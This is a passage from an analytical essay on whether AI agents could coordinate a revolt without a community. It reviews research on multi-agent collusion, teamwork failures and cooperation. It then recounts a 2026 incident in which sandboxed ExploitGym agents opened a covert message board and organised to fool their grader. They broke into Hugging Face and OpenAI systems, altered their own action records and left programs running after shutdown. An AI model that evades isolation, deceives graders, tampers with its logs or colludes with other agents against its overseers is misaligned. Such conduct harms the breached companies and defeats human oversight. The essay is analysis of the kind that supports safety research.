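These explanations are less well supported than the main result. The researchers noticed the pattern in Qwen3-8B only after their prediction had failed. They registered 14 sets of forecasts before running the relevant experiments, and only five held in full, including the set for the planted-page experiment.

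The Gemma result still poses a problem for the view that only communities have norms. The copies had no history together and did not know who the others were, but a pattern of behaviour spread among them and grew stronger as more of them followed it. The pattern fell well short of a human community's norms, because no copy enforced it and it lasted only for a four-question quiz.

### When two models share a wiki

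The researchers also put copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B on the same wiki. In the first round, Qwen used the state's name and "construction occupation share" for 51% of its titles, a form that Gemma never used. Gemma used the state's name and "Construction Employment Share" for 76% of its titles, a form that Qwen rarely used. Titles are case-sensitive, so two that a person would treat as the same can lead to different pages.

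Multiplying two copies' probabilities of choosing each title and adding the products gives the chance that they pick the same one. Gemma used only two titles, with probabilities of about 0.764 and 0.236, so two Gemma copies match with probability 0.764² + 0.236², or about 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.30 for two Qwen copies and only 0.054 for a Gemma copy paired with a Qwen copy.

Now let *x* be the share of Gemma copies in a mixed group. Two copies drawn at random are both Qwen with probability (1 − *x*)², both Gemma with probability *x*², and one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The chance that they pick the same title is therefore

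0.30(1 − *x*)² + 0.054 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.64*x*².

In an even mix, *x* is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.075 + 0.027 + 0.160, or about 26%. The two unmixed groups average 47%, so mixing lowers the match rate by 21 percentage points. The rate falls because half of all pairs contain one copy of each model, and those pairs hardly ever match.

For any two models, the weighted average of their matching rates minus the mix's matching rate is *x*(1 − *x*)*D*, where *D* is the sum, over all titles, of the squared difference between the two models' probabilities. *D* is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so mixing never raises the matching rate above the weighted average. The two rates are equal only if, for every title, both models are equally likely to choose it.

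The collusion rate fell by less than the matching rate, because a seeker needs only one holder to match. With 8 copies of each model, the collusion rate was 60%, compared with a weighted average of 66%. With 2 of each, it was 30%, compared with 45%. All 11 mixtures of the two models colluded less than their weighted average, so mixing models may be a safeguard, though a weak one in large groups.

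Tan and colleagues write that each model "forms its own community", meaning that seekers find answers mostly on pages written by copies of their own model. In a group with four copies of each model, Qwen's seekers took 40% of their chances to collude and Gemma's took 50%. When four copies of one model played without the other model, the rates were 37% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. The mixed group therefore behaved much like two separate groups of four sharing a wiki.

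These are not communities in the sense of premise (3), because the copies do not recognise one another as members. The wiki hides who wrote each note, and a Qwen copy misses Gemma's pages only because it doesn't generate their titles. To check whether copies favour notes by their own model, the researchers had three models rewrite the same notes and showed the rewritten notes to copies of all three. Some models' wording influenced every reader more, but after adjusting for this, copies responded no more strongly to their own model's notes than to the others'.

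In some games, the instructions told each copy that the other participants were copies of it with the same weights. Compared with instructions that mentioned only "other instances of the same agent", this raised Gemma's collusion rate by 18 points with 4 copies and 11 points with 8. It had little or no effect in groups of 16 or more, which colluded even without being told this.

### Tasks where more copies do worse

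One match is enough in the wiki quiz, but many joint actions require everyone to take part. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies in games where they had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls. The copies chose at the same time and could not communicate. In some games a copy could take a target only if the other chose a different one, while in others both had to choose the same target in the same step.

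With an ordinary reasoning prompt, two copies of a Qwen model completed 97% of the games in which they had to choose together, but 41% of those in which they had to divide the targets. The copies would reach for the same ball, collide, revise their choices in the same way and collide again. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap.

The high score for choosing together depended on both copies seeing the targets listed in the same order. When the researchers reversed the list for one copy, success at choosing together fell from 97% to zero, while success at dividing the targets rose from 41% to 95%. Copies working in different companies see inputs that differ by much more than the order of a list, so experiments that give every copy the same prompt may exaggerate how well copies would coordinate in practice.

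Teams also became less successful at choosing together under every ordinary prompt as the researchers increased their size from two copies to five. A decline would be expected if the copies chose independently. If each of *N* copies picks the right target with probability *p*, all of them do so with probability *p*ᴺ. With *p* = 95%, that is 90% for two copies, 77% for five and about 0.1% for 128.

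So extra copies improve the odds if only one has to succeed, as in the quiz or a series of escape attempts, but reduce them if all must succeed. The threshold game, which needs 60 rebels out of 100, falls between these cases. When its players choose independently, a larger group with the same 60% threshold is more likely to succeed only if each player is more than 60% likely to join.

To divide the targets, the copies needed both a difference between them and a rule for using it. Yuan and colleagues labelled one copy the leader and the other the follower, but the labels alone did not help, because both copies still reasoned their way to the same ball. The researchers then added instructions to work out whether a target needs one agent or several and to divide the targets by role. With both the labels and the instructions, the copies completed more than 99% of games. Without the labels, and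 with randomness turned off, copies given the same instructions almost never succeeded in dividing the targets.

Some models settle who does what with less help. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over which of them would pursue which goal. Agents using five of the seven models tested resolved more than 90% of the conflicts in the first round without negotiating. The results varied too much between models for this to be a general ability of AI agents.

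Adjusting to one another over several rounds seems to be harder. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of humans with groups of language models in a game where everyone guesses a number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The models changed their guesses too often, overreacted to feedback and mostly did worse than people. Similar reasoning can make the overreaction worse. If ten copies learn that their total is 10 too high and each lowers its guess by 10, the total falls by 100 instead of 10. A revolt that met resistance would require constant adjustments of this kind.

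Copies also did badly when their interests conflicted. In another of Yuan and colleagues' tests, five copies drew on a shared resource, such as a stock of fish, that would collapse if they took too much. With the ordinary prompt, the resource lasted about three of the twelve rounds on average. Telling each copy to predict what the others would do helped only slightly, because a copy that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take its share first. If the copies had reasoned as Hofstadter recommended, they would all have limited what they took.

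### From a shared answer to a joint plan

These experiments refute premise (2) if it means that machines need a community to coordinate at all. Its defender has already narrowed the premise to a claim about risky joint action that meets resistance, and the experiments barely test that claim.

In the wiki quiz, one copy passes on an answer by writing a note, and another copy reads it. A plan has many steps that depend on one another. Suppose a plan had ten steps, each requiring one such transfer, and the copies could not retry. At 56%, the average success rate for 128 copies, all ten steps would succeed about 0.3% of the time. At Gemma's rate of 93%, they would all succeed 48% of the time. The quiz also gives every copy the same simple job, so it does not test whether copies can divide up roles.

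The copies also risked nothing. The instructions forbade sharing but named no penalty, nobody tried to catch offenders, and a seeker that chose the wrong title could still guess. In the threshold game, this is like setting the loss *c* close to zero. The results therefore cannot show whether a copy would still take part if it expected its developer to retrain or delete it. The experiments also assigned the copies the goal of answering questions correctly. They tested whether copies would break a rule to do better at an assigned task, which provides little evidence about whether copies would ever want to take power.

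The quiz was also harder than real conditions because most wikis have a search function and a list of recent changes, which let agents find one another's pages without guessing the exact title. Agents also need to find a meeting place only once. They can then exchange messages there to agree on the next step and assign roles, so the odds of completing a ten-step plan need not shrink with every step.

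## How well groups of AI agents work together

Agents that have found a place to exchange messages still have to work together. Researchers have mostly studied this with agents that can talk openly and have nothing to hide, which should be the easy case, yet many of the groups did badly. A defender of the argument from lack of community could conclude that machines are too poor at teamwork to revolt, whatever their goals.

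### Teams that do worse than a single agent

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and noted that such teams often gain very little on popular tests. They identified 14 ways teams fail by closely reading 150 records. Some failures come from bad design or from not checking the result. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores what another told it or doesn't ask about something unclear. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports further problems in teams whose agents have different owners. For example, an agent may never discover that another has an ability it needs.

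In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 set-ups, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing power the same. The teams' results ranged from 81% better than a single agent's to 70% worse. Teams did best at financial analysis, where a lead agent could hand out separate pieces of work. They did worst at planning tasks in which each step had to fit the earlier ones. On those tasks, all four kinds of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent.

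Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of sharing information. A single agent has everything it has learned in one place, but team members have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail and uses computing power. Teams also amplified errors, by 17.2-fold when members worked independently and by 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked the work. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tended to make the results worse.

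A revolt would involve many steps that depend on one another, so these results support the defender's case. But ten agents that share one agent's computing power get a tenth each. That is a fair way to measure efficiency, though it is less informative about what a team could do if every agent had a full budget.

In those tests, all the agents in a team worked towards the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something scarce. In one set-up, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs to run overnight, and the shared computing budget was too small for all the jobs. In another, agents had to get corrections to a program tested and approved before a deadline. In a third, they sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. For comparison, a single agent handled everybody's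 requests. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Set-up | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Program corrections | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In a fourth set-up, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one member of the group had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams of agents did.

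With the computing budget, Sonnet 5 agents were more passive in larger teams. The share that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. GPT and Qwen agents interfered too much, cancelling or cutting back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so it may have helped the group at the expense of the people whose jobs were cancelled or cut back.

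Letting agents message each other did not always help. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when the agents could only read shared notes and about 70% when they could also send messages. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs on the meal and trip tasks, an agent made a claim about somebody that it had no basis for. If Collins is right that collective intelligence depends on honesty, inventing claims like this would ruin a long conspiracy. However, Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that the invented claims caused the teams' failures.

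### Leaving safety to somebody else

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom while another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim was cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide whether to miss too many cases or overspend. Sepsis affected 28 of the 100 test patients, so the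 program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

To write a program that detects sepsis, either one agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models do not always behave worse in teams. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

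Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it if they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

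Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the project manager write out the safety requirements at the start.

Developers train agents to stick to their assigned task, so an agent that ignores a problem in someone else's code may only be doing as it was told. A copy that leaves the hard part to others would be a poor conspirator, but it might also treat reporting another agent's rule-breaking as someone else's job. A plot among machines would then be safer from informers than the human plots in Virginia and Salvador were. This is a guess, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether agents report one another.

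### Why poor teamwork is weak protection

A group of agents can fail at the part of its job that protects people and still do the rest well. The sepsis teams did worse on safety but better on cost, because a program that misses more patients also spends less. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in simulated consulting and software firms, where teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less well aligned with human values.

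Some harmful work also suits teams. Looking for weaknesses in software is easy to divide, because many agents can search separately and only one has to find something. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Teams can also do very hard intellectual work. Many agents working together produced OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

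Many of the failures are easy to fix. At the clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the program-correction task, teams reached 97% when all the agents knew which corrections mattered most and the lead agent dropped the least important one at the start. Anyone who wanted to use a group of agents for harm could write instructions like these, and so could an agent in charge of the others.

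The defender can reply that the researchers wrote these instructions after studying what had gone wrong, and that a secret group of machines would have few chances to practice. That is a good reason to expect early attempts to fail. It is less reassuring if machines can fail harmlessly many times, or if they learn teamwork from the ordinary jobs companies give them.

The comparison with a single agent is also a problem for the defender. The teams did poorly compared with one agent that made all the decisions, but a group can work in nearly the same way if one copy decides and the rest carry out its orders. With the computing budget, teams of 4 and 8 beat the single agent's score when a lead agent was told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of 16 did not.

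### The case that superintelligence would cooperate badly

Agents that can work together may still be unwilling to. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that today's methods of developing AI would make even an extremely capable system bad at cooperation. They call these methods solipsistic because the methods treat the world as if it does not react to the AI.

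Developers train and test AI largely on fixed targets, such as a body of text or a set of exam questions. Outside the laboratory, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response to what an AI does. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants overbook to compensate, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Each system does what its designers wanted, yet by the end of the evening hundreds of people have been unable to get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. The harder an AI exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and destroy it, so more capable systems could make the problem worse.

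Much depends on their definition of cooperation, which is the process by which a society settles on a good equilibrium rather than a harmful one. An equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour, such as "nobody joins" in the threshold game. Even competition can be part of cooperation if it leads to a good result. An AI could therefore be uncooperative by this definition and still be very good at helping its own copies. One example they mention is pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. That is a bad equilibrium for customers, but most people would say the algorithms were cooperating with each other.

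The argument also assumes that developers will keep relying on fixed targets, but they can instead train agents against opponents that adapt, as they have long done for games such as Go. The most extreme system that Trivedi and colleagues consider can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own release. That exception makes their conclusion much easier to reach, because a superintelligence might learn to predict the response too. Even if they are right, they are warning about AI that damages the society around it, which does little to show that machines are harmless.

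### Similar skill, different willingness

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured skill and willingness separately. Twenty-five models from seven developers played 38 standard games against one another and against fixed strategies. In coordination games, where players benefit from making compatible choices, the models performed similarly, with coordination rates between 62% and 85%. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

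A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. But cooperation could change a lot between versions of a company's models. Among Google's faster models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50% to 1.5%, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. All of these models now have successors, whose behavior is hard to predict from these figures because cooperation changed so much between versions.

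The last of ten rounds is a useful test because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time through the ninth, never did. Rebels might face a similar situation when they are about to win, since those who had cooperated only for fear of retaliation could then turn on the rest. A human conspirator who expects this may never join. But a betrayal after the machines had taken power would come too late to help humans.

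### Partners with a secret channel

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation harms nobody outside the game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would cooperate at the expense of other players. In Liar's Bar, one of the games used, four players take turns to lay cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered an agent a secret tool to share with one other player, either a private channel or a series of strategic hints. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

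Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every time. But when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. A developer who tests a model only with wording that mentions the unfairness could get a misleadingly good result.

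In tests of actual play with four small models, once a pair had a working tool, the partners coordinated against the other two players and pulled ahead in points. An in-group can therefore form after one offer and one reply, between agents with no loyalty to each other and no shared history beyond the game.

The experiment made this easy, because the researchers supplied the tools, told the agents to win and set no penalty for accepting. They even used the hints to tell partners in Liar's Bar not to challenge each other. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but all eight open-weight models responded as before.

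An alliance also requires both models to agree. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the hints with, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. One refusal can block an alliance between two models, but a revolt that needs 60 rebels out of 100 could go ahead even if one model refused.

### Moltbook

None of these groups had to last beyond a task or a game. The largest body of evidence on lasting ties comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in forums called submolts, and they comment and vote on one another's posts. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some debated whether they were conscious, some founded a religion based on crustaceans, and some declared humanity obsolete.

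Humans had a large part in this. Moltbook's agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to write something. A person set up each agent and wrote the files that describe its personality. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), that person in practice determined what the agent believed and which topics it took up. Owners could also tell their agents to post at any time. Moltbook had left its database unsecured, so people could post as any agent. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

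In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used OpenClaw's schedule to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that keeps to its schedule posts at fairly even intervals, which become uneven when a person steps in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, for example, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans.

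The measure is rough, because an agent can post unevenly for other reasons, and one that posts at regular intervals may still be following its owner's script. But Li also traced the origins of six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The manifestos against humanity are therefore poor evidence that machines want to revolt.

Studies disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found "interaction without influence". Agents hardly changed what they wrote about in response to votes or to the agents they interacted with, and none stayed prominent for long. By contrast, *MoltNet* (2026), which studied 148,000 agents over one month, found that they posted more after getting many upvotes and then drifted away from their assigned personalities. They also adopted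 the norms of particular forums and objected when others broke them.

The disagreement may come partly from the studies measuring different things, since an agent can pick up a forum's style without changing what it writes about. Owners may also explain some of it, because they could see the upvotes and may have prompted a popular agent to post more. Still, the objections that *MoltNet* describes are a form of norm enforcement, which Tan and colleagues did not find in their wiki quiz. These objections bring Moltbook a little closer to being a community.

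The evidence on lasting ties is more consistent. In Ning Li's data, about 94% of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment, and autonomous agents returned one another's comments far less often than people do on social networks. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found few close-knit groups. On average, only about 11% of the pairs among an agent's contacts were in contact with each other.

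These ties did not grow much stronger as the site got older. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit let users create their own forums. About 25% of Moltbook's active agents ever wrote a comment, compared with 41% of Reddit's active users. Exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way, and what agents discussed in a forum had less and less to do with the forum's name.

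*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity on Moltbook was very unevenly distributed and that attention to posts faded over time, much as in human online communities. But such patterns can arise wherever many participants compete for limited attention, even if no two of them interact more than once. Moltbook's agents mostly posted without engaging with one another. They had little opportunity to do otherwise, because many of them ran only briefly every few hours and had no joint task.

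### Pairs that keep talking

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave fifty agents a better chance to form ties. Each agent had a written personality, kept its own memory and could contact the others in public or in private. None had a task. The researchers ran the experiment ten times from the same starting point. In every run, the agents contacted many others at first, then most pairs stopped talking and a few continued.

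A pair counted as "sustained" once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. Some pairs formed in several of the ten worlds, more often than expected by chance, even after adjusting for how sociable each agent was. Similarity in personality barely predicted which pairs would last. Pairs were more likely to last if both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met.

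These ties are the best evidence in this literature against the claim that machines could never form lasting bonds. However, a sustained pair had about an 81% chance of remaining one from each hour to the next, so it would last only about five more hours on average. The same pairs re-formed more often than expected with the original model and set of personalities, but not with the alternatives that the researchers tried.

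Alisch and colleagues also swapped memories between agents. When an agent received another's memories, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. If a relationship between two agents depends on what they remember, it is stored at least partly in files, which an operator can copy, edit or delete in a way that no ruler could with the memories of a human community.

### Skill, willingness and ties

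People who say that machines have no community often mean that machines cannot work together, do not want to, and have no bonds with one another. These are separate claims, and some groups in the experiments fit one but not another. GPT-5 Nano had the skill to coordinate but hardly ever cooperated. The sepsis teams had a shared goal and no rivals, so they had no reason to hold back, but they neglected overall safety. The partners in Liar's Bar worked together effectively without any earlier tie. Alisch's pairs formed ties but had no joint task.

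A revolt would require skill and willingness. Lasting ties are an important source of willingness among people, but machines can become willing through an instruction, training or an offer that helps them win a game. Moltbook therefore supports premise (3), that machines have no community, but not premise (2), that acting together requires a community.

The three can also change at very different speeds. After a few sentences of instruction, the clinic teams went from doing worse than a single agent to doing better. Willingness changed with the wording of an offer and from one version of a model to the next. Ties probably depend on how much memory developers give agents and how long they let the agents run, which are both commercial decisions.

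Ties between agents might still matter if one copy had to accept deletion so that others could escape. No agent in these experiments had to give up nearly that much, so the results don't show whether machines would need something like loyalty to make such a sacrifice.

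## What AI agents did in 2026 when they found a way to talk

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Some put their own tasks at risk to help the others, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a better test of premise (3), that machines are separate units without a community, than the teamwork experiments are, because nobody had given these agents a joint task or a way to communicate.

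Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own findings, and a longer technical report accompanies it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, wrote the other account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

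### A request for help

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent has to use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and let some of them work for days.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no access to the flag. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

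The sandboxes were separate, but they all drew software from one shared store. An agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in the store and realised it could leave notes for them. Late on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one newcomer wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used this message board.

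About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Wijk and colleagues often saw an agent immediately understand a message that seemed too short to make sense on its own. They suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they were similar AIs working on similar tasks.

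The agents may also have learned to leave notes during training. On 12 May, while OpenAI was training new research models, an agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI deleted these messages when it rebuilt the store in early July. But according to its technical report, the model behind the July board had gone through training while the earlier board existed, and training had reinforced this kind of communication. The habit may therefore have survived in the model's weights. This could explain why agents set up two boards on 8 July, five hours apart, even though the founder of the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first.

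### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget arrived. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the new agent could take over the research.

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

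The agents wanted a cheat that would work on every task. According to a short summary by Greenblatt, in less than four hours they found a way to produce any flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Teams formed to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face began because some agents thought it might hold useful records or code. They got in by combining exposed passwords with previously unknown security flaws. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions.

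On the morning of 11 July, one agent confirmed that a way in worked. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack at that point, and the share soon passed 90%. This looks like the threshold game, with most agents joining once success seemed likely. But each agent may simply have reacted to the same news, like the people in Searle's park who all ran from the same rain. That would not explain why several agents then took charge and assigned the others to separate "lanes" of work.

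The agents also developed rules for shared work. "HOLD" told others to wait, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and some files had an owner, and only the owner could change them. One such file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner returned and thanked the teammate.

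Mailboxes spread in a similar way. The first, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, made its own to avoid searching the crowded board and asked others to use it. Agents that came across mailboxes began to copy the idea, and by the end of 13 July they had sent more than 19,000 messages using them.

That morning, an agent had posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding digital signatures to show that a message came from the agent that first claimed the name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A later group of agents that rediscovered the board also began signing messages.

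Humans invented mailboxes and signatures, and the model had presumably read about both, so Collins could say that the intelligence was in the inventors. But the agents recognised when they needed these tools and got others to use them, without having grown up in any society. They went further than the groups in the naming game, whose rules rewarded every match.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

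Some experiments could help the group but would endanger the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. In one early case, an agent announced a test that might crash it, ran the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

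One agent promised to sacrifice its task for an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent weighed the budget it would waste against "continuity and fairness" and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. In Gilbert's account, parties to a joint commitment, such as José and Marta, have the standing to rebuke each other in this way. The rebuke seems to have affected the agent as it would a person, whether or not agents can owe each other anything.

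The volunteers often sacrificed little. Many were about to run out of budget, or thought they had already failed because their records showed that they had seen the flag. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. In the threshold game, the loss *c* would be close to zero for such an agent. But an agent that would shut down before the results arrived could not expect a gain *b* either, so the small loss does not fully explain why it volunteered. Some agents described their actions as altruistic.

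One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report on the grader after the agent that wrote it had shut down. Several agents tried this. The agent that proposed it set up its own version but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

That is close to free riding, which Olson would expect to be common in a group of this size. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others, though agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks, and a small fraction stayed focused on those tasks. Most agents posted their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare.

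### Conflicts, errors and collapse

The agents did not always follow the rules. One complained that many others were violating a hold. Another said it would carry out a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, then allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. A third found that somebody had changed its files despite its hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. OpenAI also quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking a shared queue and that the agent had "ignored our pause requests".

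Overconfident claims also spread among the agents. The sandboxes sometimes crashed and restarted in waves, and one agent concluded from two waves that they came at regular intervals. It persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave, which came much later than the agent had predicted. These agents do not seem to have invented their reports, which Collins might have feared they would, but a sincere guess can also mislead a group.

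The agents' biggest mistake was about how they were graded. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they worked out on the first night. Instead, they spent days on elaborate schemes and broke into another company, none of which raised their scores. Hundreds of agents relied on the same paper and reached the same wrong conclusion about the grading, and talking to one another did not correct it. The copies in the prediction-market study had a similar weakness.

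At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including nearly all the attack's leaders. All eleven of its most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and the attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Unlike the plots in Virginia and Salvador, the attack lost its leaders without anyone trying to stop it.

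The board, however, was still there after those agents were gone. Agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. A group of agents can therefore pass on what it has gained to later agents that its members never met.

### Why they joined and why they told no human

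Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model tagged every motive each agent expressed, so the counts add up to more than 100.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
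| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its choice, but the overall pattern is plausible. Nearly all the agents wanted to pass their test, and a method of fooling the grader would have helped each of them, just as higher wages would help every worker in Olson's factory. The main difference is that few of the agents left the effort to others.

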